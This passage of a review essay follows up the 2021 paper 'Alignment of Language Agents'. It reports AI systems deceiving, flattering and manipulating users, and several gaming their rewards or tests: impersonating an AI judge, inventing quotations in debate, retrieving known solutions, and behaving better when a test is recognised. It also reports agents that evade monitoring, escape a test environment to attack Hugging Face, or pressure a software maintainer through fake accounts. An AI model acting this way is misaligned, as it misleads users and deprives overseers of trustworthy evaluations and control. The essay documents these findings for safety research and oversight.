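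Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) in effect tested both the worry and the safeguard in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They cite Everitt's work on feedback tampering but not the 2021 paper. Carroll had also led the 2023 critique of that paper's definition of manipulation.

They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other AI models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs up or down. The researchers trained the model towards conversations that got a thumbs up and away from those that got a thumbs down, then collected new conversations and repeated the process.

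In one setting the model had to book a trip, but the booking tool always failed, which the user couldn't see. Users reacted badly when told of the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. The false claim meets every clause of the 2021 definition of deception, because training rewarded the model for the user's mistaken approval. In another setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. In a third, it encouraged users who wanted approval for drug use or violence.

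The most worrying result came when the researchers made only 2% of users in the therapy setting reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background information and behaved well with everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original. An experiment such as Akbulut's, which averages over thousands of recruited participants, could miss manipulation this selective.

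The safeguards Williams and colleagues tried were only partly effective. Mixing in ordinary safety training, even as three-quarters of the data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's scores on standard tests. They also had a separate AI judge remove harmful conversations from the training data, which is close to the 2021 suggestion of a separate evaluator. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about the booking but discouraged people from travelling, which is harder for a judge to flag as harmful.

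The study's use of simulated users is a weakness, because many real people would not reward a therapist for encouraging their addiction. Williams and colleagues answer that a small minority of users who would is enough to produce the behaviour, which the 2% result supports. They also found similar behaviour in larger models, up to 27 billion parameters. A concurrent study by Wen and colleagues, with real people and lower stakes, found that training on human feedback could make a model better at convincing evaluators that its wrong answers were right. Paid evaluators are harder than users to target individually, because a model usually has no information about the person who will rate it.

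### Pressure on a human gatekeeper

The 2021 paper also warned that an agent could talk its gatekeeper into giving it more freedom. A related case occurred in a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The institute reported that no harm resulted.

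The maintainer was a gatekeeper for the software, not for the model. Mythos 5 already had internet access, whereas the agent imagined in "Alignment of Language Agents" had to persuade someone to give it that freedom. The paper anticipated the tactic, since several accounts making the same demand are a form of peer pressure. But its definition of manipulation depends on how the person responds, so if a maintainer ignores the pressure, the model hasn't manipulated anyone, however hard it tried. Counting manipulative messages, as Akbulut and colleagues do, also catches failed attempts.

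### Hopes and doubts about debate

*Alignment of Language Agents* discusses debate at more length than any other remedy. Irving had proposed it in 2018 with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winning system. The judge doesn't need to be able to solve the problem. If one side presents a fifty-step calculation with an error in the twentieth step, the other side can point to that step, and the judge has to check only that one.

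The hope is that both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium, a situation in which neither could do better by changing its strategy alone. This assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

Kenton and colleagues weren't sure that debate between agents favours the truth, because it rewards whatever convinces the judge, and a simple lie can be more convincing than a complicated truth. Debate can also solve harder problems than ordinary reinforcement learning. If the judge can do only a polynomial amount of computation, reinforcement learning from its feedback can solve problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check. Debate can reach PSPACE, a class believed to be larger, which covers everything a computer can solve with a limited amount of memory, however long it takes. That is usually an argument for debate, but it also means that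 debaters could learn more complicated behaviour and become better deceivers. Kenton and colleagues still thought it probably better to have agents that could debate, because they hoped that what people find convincing would mostly be true.

Three years later, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate using AI judges and models that had not been trained to debate. They took 128 questions from each of nine collections, covering reading, mathematics, logic, science and images, and reduced each question to two answers. Two copies of Gemini Pro 1.5 defended opposite answers for three rounds. In a comparison called consultancy, a single copy defended one answer, which was wrong half the time, while the judge questioned it. The judges also answered the questions alone.

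Judges did better after debate than after consultancy on all nine collections, but this is a low bar, since a consultant who is wrong half the time is a poor adviser. Against judges answering alone, the results were mixed:

- On reading questions, where only the debaters could see the article, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. Judges did better still if they simply read the article themselves.
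- On other text questions, debate helped GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037), and for Gemini Pro 1.0 the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.1). Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 were more accurate alone.
- On questions with images, which only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge, there was no significant difference (p = 0.11).

A further comparison, in which Gemini chose which answer to defend, is more relevant to deception. It chose correctly on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type. When it argued without an opponent, judges found it about equally convincing whether its answer was right or wrong, so training on their verdicts could reinforce its mistakes. With an opponent present, they caught far more of the wrong answers but also rejected some right ones.

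Debaters also won more often when they defended the correct answer, which supports the assumption about lying. But developers had trained all these models to be honest, among other things, which may have made them poor liars. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that, without training, debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

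The 2021 paper said it was an open question whether debate works with real people. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report somewhat encouraging results in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, then showed them a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, but stayed roughly the same with consultancy, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of its rise may be luck, and 57.6% is still a low score with two options.

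AI judges varied much more. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%.

Carro and colleagues also had AI judges discuss their verdicts in panels. When all three panellists were copies of the same model, a judge who was alone in being right gave in 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for a judge who was alone in being wrong. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern. The researchers suggest that the same-model result could challenge the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. This evidence is rather indirect, because the panellists were judges, not debaters, and prompts had told them what to believe.

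*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) raises a simpler difficulty: exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as a flaw.

None of these experiments trained the debaters, although the 2021 doubt was about what debaters would learn. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested that directly in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* by training a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The researchers kept the correct answers out of the training and used them to check when the judge's verdicts drifted from the truth.

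When trained without debate, the model was rewarded if the judge accepted its solution. It learned to insert comments that posed as the judge or as another participant. The impersonation rate was about 90% when training was 30% complete and almost 100% by 60%. The model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. These rates are for an experimental model fooling an AI judge, so they aren't an estimate of how often released chatbots deceive people. But the experiment does show that training can make a model deceive almost constantly even though nobody asked it to.

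With debate, a second copy of the model was rewarded for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong. Late in training, the solver no longer impersonated anyone, and the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without debate, and didn't decline afterward. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without it and training on the correct answers, which reached 77.3%. The lasting accuracy matters more than the two extra points, because on tasks without known answers, researchers can't tell when to stop training.

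The critic, however, behaved much as "Alignment of Language Agents" had warned. In early runs it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The researchers had to impose limits of up to 150 words, and they think that without such restrictions debate training will probably end with debaters exploiting the judge. When they weakened the judge, the critic routinely made up quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions made no difference to what it learned, because it was rewarded only for winning.

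Debate therefore made the solutions more accurate without making the critic honest. That may be good enough in mathematics, where a bluff about a calculation can be checked. The researchers expect persuasive but unsound arguments to be much harder to catch on questions of judgement, where people would most need the help.

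## What became of its warnings about gamed objectives and harmful content?

Objective gaming means scoring well on the stated objective by exploiting its flaws while failing to do what the designer wanted. Kenton and colleagues had many examples from outside language, such as a boat in a racing game that went round in circles instead of finishing the race, but only two from language systems.

In 2020 Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to summarise text. People compared summaries, a reward model learned to predict their preferences, and the summariser learned to write whatever the reward model scored highly. This improved the summaries up to a point. When the summariser was optimised further, the reward model still scored its summaries highly, but people rated them poorly.

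The other case is the 2017 negotiation experiment by Mike Lewis and colleagues, in which a program also learned to deceive. The program's reward depended only on the deal it reached. By practising against earlier versions of itself, it developed a way of negotiating that worked on those versions but that people couldn't understand.

A designer who notices that Lewis's reward left out readable language can add a term for it. The summariser's problem is harder to fix because its reward already came from human judgement. Kenton and colleagues gave three reasons why such a reward can still be gamed: the reward model may learn imperfectly from the judgements, the judgements may cover too few kinds of output, or the judges may be fooled.

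### Measuring the effect

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI measured the damage done by an imperfect reward model. They don't cite the DeepMind paper, but they do cite a 2020 article on gamed objectives that Kenton, Everitt and Mikulik co-wrote.

Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They used its ratings to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised a language model against a small reward model (the proxy) and recorded the scores the large one gave to the same answers (the true score).

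They optimised in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's score is the reward. To measure the amount of optimisation they used a distance $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which says how far the model's output has moved from where it started. The true score $R$ followed these curves:

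$$\text{Best-of-}n:\quad R = d(\alpha-\beta d)$$

$$\text{Reinforcement learning:}\quad R = d(\alpha-\beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast the true score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the proxy's flaws reduce it. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the true score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. In reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

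With the invented values $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=0.5$, choosing among about 150 answers works best, and choosing among 24 million would be no better than taking the model's first answer. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for $n$ up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues think the true score falls, rather than levelling off, mostly because optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, a reward model may have learned from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length long after it has stopped helping. Random noise in the proxy would not explain the fall. If the proxy equalled true quality plus random noise, picking high scorers would partly select for noise, but quality would still rise; if the noise varied as much as quality does, half of every gain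 in proxy score would be a real gain in quality.

Larger reward models and more data reduced the problem. A penalty for moving away from the starting model did no better than stopping early, although this result may depend on the training settings. Kenton and colleagues had discussed another remedy, updating the reward model with fresh human judgements during training, and noted that it was hard to do in practice. The 2022 formula gives a rough estimate of its benefit. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and distances add up, splitting the training into $k$ rounds raises the final true score by $\beta d\log k$. Each doubling of the number of rounds therefore adds the same amount but may double the cost of collecting judgements.

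Some later methods train a model on people's preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods have the same flaw, and that the reinforcement-learning curve fits them too when GPT-4's preferences are used as the true score.

Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might no longer hold once models were capable enough to actively manipulate the proxy. The Gemini model that learned to impersonate its judge in the 2026 debate experiment is an example of such manipulation.

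### The flattering chatbot

The 2022 experiment used a stand-in for people that was right by definition, so it couldn't show what happens when the people giving feedback are wrong. OpenAI provided an example on 24 April 2025, when it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later.

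OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery and decided to launch it based on the users' reactions.

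The trial was poorly suited to catching the problem because it measured user approval, which the update had been partly trained to win. A separate measure, such as whether users still thought the advice was good a month later, would have been more likely to catch it.

The case fits what Kenton and colleagues had said about rewards learned from people, though OpenAI didn't mention their paper in its account. It is less clear whether the users were fooled, since many may have enjoyed the praise. OpenAI also described its assessment as early and couldn't say how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed.

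### Models that cheat on tests

Most evidence since then concerns tool-using agents that write code, and most researchers now call the behaviour reward hacking. Developers train these agents on programming tasks and reward them for passing automatic tests. An agent that finds the answer online, or writes code that passes the tests without solving the problem, gets the same reward as one that solves it.

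Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collects many cases of reward hacking. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, had an AI auditor examine 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a standard programming benchmark. The auditor judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved a known solution. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, removed every route to the answer and found that nearly every model still searched for it, mostly on the hardest problems. The models searched the project's history for the official fix, then the raw files that store that history, then the rest of the disk. Gui argues that they learned this habit in training environments where they could find the answer.

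Several groups have tested whether it helps to tell a model not to cheat. METR, which evaluates AI models, tried different wordings in 2025. Anthropic used coding problems that a model could pass only by cheating. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives the cheating rates. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts and had all 1,518 attempts audited.

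| Test | Cheating with no instruction | Cheating when told not to |
|---|---|---|
| METR, 2025 | 80% | 70% to 95%, depending on the wording |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Kouremetis, 22 models | 33.0% | 8.5% with the strictest prompt |

The tasks and models differ too much for these rows to show a trend. Instructions can help, but they don't reliably stop the behaviour. METR got the 95% figure when it asked the model to use only methods the task's designer would have intended. In Kouremetis's study, four models cheated more when told not to, and some of the cheating moved from web searches to probing the test's infrastructure.

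The AI security company Gray Swan launched the most recent comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that was asked to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using.

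Low cheating rates are encouraging but need careful interpretation. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, ran a different set of tasks and found that Opus 5.5 cheated about 30% of the time and Fable 5.2 about 10%. On one task, Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying it as a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely changed the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1. These results are quick and tentative, but if they hold, a model that recognises a test may look more honest in it than it is in actual use. Fable 5.2 also sometimes misreported the numbers in its own code, which made a cheat look like an honest solution and at first led peralice to think the grader was at fault.

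Cheating can also spread between agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' work. In the first round, when there was nothing to copy, 33% cheated. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated.

In July 2026 something similar happened outside an experiment. About 1,200 OpenAI agents were taking a cybersecurity test and were supposed to be isolated. According to Faisal, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Some escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to find the answers. The gaming harmed a company that had nothing to do with the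 task, whereas Kenton and colleagues had treated gaming as a way for a system to fail at its task.

### What else a model learns when it learns to cheat

In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of whether cheating leads to worse behaviour. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on real programming tasks where those cheats worked. Once it had learned to cheat, the model also began to deceive people, interfere with monitoring and sabotage safety research, although it had not been trained to. When asked to work on code for detecting cheats, it tried to weaken that code 12% of the time.

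Rogero notes that ordinary training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks, so developers who tested the model only in conversation would miss the problem. Telling the model during training that cheating was allowed worked better. This may be because the model then learns to follow a strange instruction rather than to break a rule, but Rogero says nobody understands well why the method works. It also has known gaps.

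Anthropic's August 2026 follow-up, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, suggests a narrower lesson. Researchers trained a large model on 80 of Anthropic's own training environments in which they knew a model could cheat. In simulations, the model made unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade monitoring, but it behaved well when there was no clear grader. It seems to have learned to pursue reward by any means rather than to do harm in general. That is only partly reassuring for users, because much of an agent's work is graded in some way.

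The 2021 request for more examples of gaming is now easy to meet. For example, *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) includes a controlled test adapted from the AI Safety Gridworlds, a 2017 set of simple grid-based tests that, as the DeepMind paper noted, didn't focus on language. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, by Reward Hacking in the Wild, gathers 3,607 public complaints about AI agents in real use. An AI classifier labelled 217 as reward hacking and 328 as flattery. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people only post about what they notice, so the collection is useful for finding cases but not for estimating how common they are.

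### Harmful content

The paper's section on harmful content covers discrimination, which can be openly offensive or visible only in statistics, as when a model more often writes about doctors as men. Kenton and colleagues feared that language agents could entrench discriminatory norms and make them harder to challenge. They also listed incitement to violence, dangerous information such as how to make weapons, and bad advice to people in distress. As an example of bad advice, they cited a 2020 trial of GPT-3 as a medical chatbot, in which a test patient asked whether to kill themselves and GPT-3 said yes.

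This part of the paper soon had a much larger successor. In December 2021 Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind published *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, which cites the March paper and shares four of its six authors: Weidinger, Kenton, Gabriel and Irving. It describes 21 risks in six areas:

- discrimination, exclusion and toxic language;
- leaks of private or dangerous information;
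- misinformation;
- malicious use;
- harms from talking to a system that seems human;
- effects on jobs, access and the environment.

Unlike the March paper, this one covers malicious use and job loss. That makes it more useful to a company deciding whether to release a model, which has to consider every kind of harm. But it doesn't trace the harms to a single cause, as the earlier paper did with misspecification. A revised version in 2022, *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models*, separated risks already observed from those only anticipated.

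DeepMind also tried to build safer systems. GopherCite, which Jacob Menick and colleagues presented in March 2022, searched the web and supported each answer with a quotation. The 2021 paper had suggested that AI debaters might need to cite evidence to refute lies, and Mikulik and Irving worked on both papers. People judged GopherCite's answers plausible and supported for 80% of a set of factual questions and 67% of a set that called for longer explanations. When the system declined to answer the third of questions on which its confidence was lowest, the figures rose to 90% and 80%. The GopherCite paper notes that a real quotation can support a false claim.

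Weidinger, Gabriel and Irving also worked on Sparrow, a chatbot described in a September 2022 paper. Amelia Glaese and colleagues wrote 23 rules for it, such as not making threats and not claiming to be human. They paid people to try to make the chatbot break a particular rule, and used the results to train a model that spotted violations. Afterwards, people who tried to trick Sparrow into breaking a rule succeeded 8% of the time, about a third as often as with the chatbot it started from. When Sparrow answered factual questions with evidence, the evidence supported the answer 78% of the time. However, it still showed statistical biases. Each rule applies to one reply at a time, so the rules don't catch a bias that appears only across many replies, such as usually calling doctors "he".

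Gray Swan now measures how often a single attempt to get dangerous information gets past a model's safeguards. The rate for GPT-6.2 Astra is 1.4% on chemical weapons and 2.9% on biological weapons, compared with 5.7% and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. These figures cover misuse, not accidents, and a determined attacker can try more than once.

Advice to people in distress has proved harder to get right, partly because a harmful reply can look like a supportive one. During the GPT-4o episode, a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and it supplied them, according to a Bloomberg report recounted in *The User Is Always… a Genius!* OpenAI already tested its models' answers on suicide and health before release, but the tests that could block a launch mostly looked for harm by malicious users. This request was harmful only to the person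 making it, and training a model to please users makes it more likely to comply.

Ryan McBain and colleagues published a more systematic test in 2025. They asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each, and compared the replies with clinicians' ratings of how risky a direct answer would be. None of the chatbots answered the riskiest questions directly. They were inconsistent on questions of intermediate risk and sometimes withheld safe, useful information.

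Models can handle single questions more easily than the long conversations that people in crisis may have. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. On a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended 91% of the time, up from 77%, according to OpenAI's automated graders. The improvement is large, but OpenAI chose both the conversations and the standard, and the remaining 9% matters a great deal with so many people involved.

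### Training on AI-generated text

Kenton and colleagues expected models to start learning from other models' text and feared a feedback loop in which a model grows more confident in its own output.

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, none of whom worked on the 2021 paper, tested an extreme version in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate replacement text, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Rare content disappeared first, and later models produced nonsense. This happens partly because of sampling. If one sentence in a thousand mentions a certain village, a sample of a thousand sentences leaves the village out 37% of the time, and a model trained only on that sample can't recover it.

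Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that developers don't normally throw away their old data. They analysed linear regression, a much simpler kind of model, where the error can be calculated exactly. If each generation's data replaces the last, the error after $n$ generations is $n$ times the original. If the new data is added to the old, the error never exceeds

$$1+\frac{1}{2^2}+\frac{1}{3^2}+\dots=\frac{\pi^2}{6}\approx 1.64$$

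times the original, however many generations follow. Their experiments with language models also showed no collapse when the data accumulated. The prediction was therefore right about the data, but the damage depends on how much human text stays in the mix.

A milder version of the loop Kenton and colleagues described occurred, though not through web scraping. OpenAI built a reward model to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality, and it happened to score answers higher when they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Rogero reports that models trained on this reward learned to mention them, that OpenAI used some of their output to train further models, and that by April 2026 several versions of ChatGPT were mentioning goblins very often.
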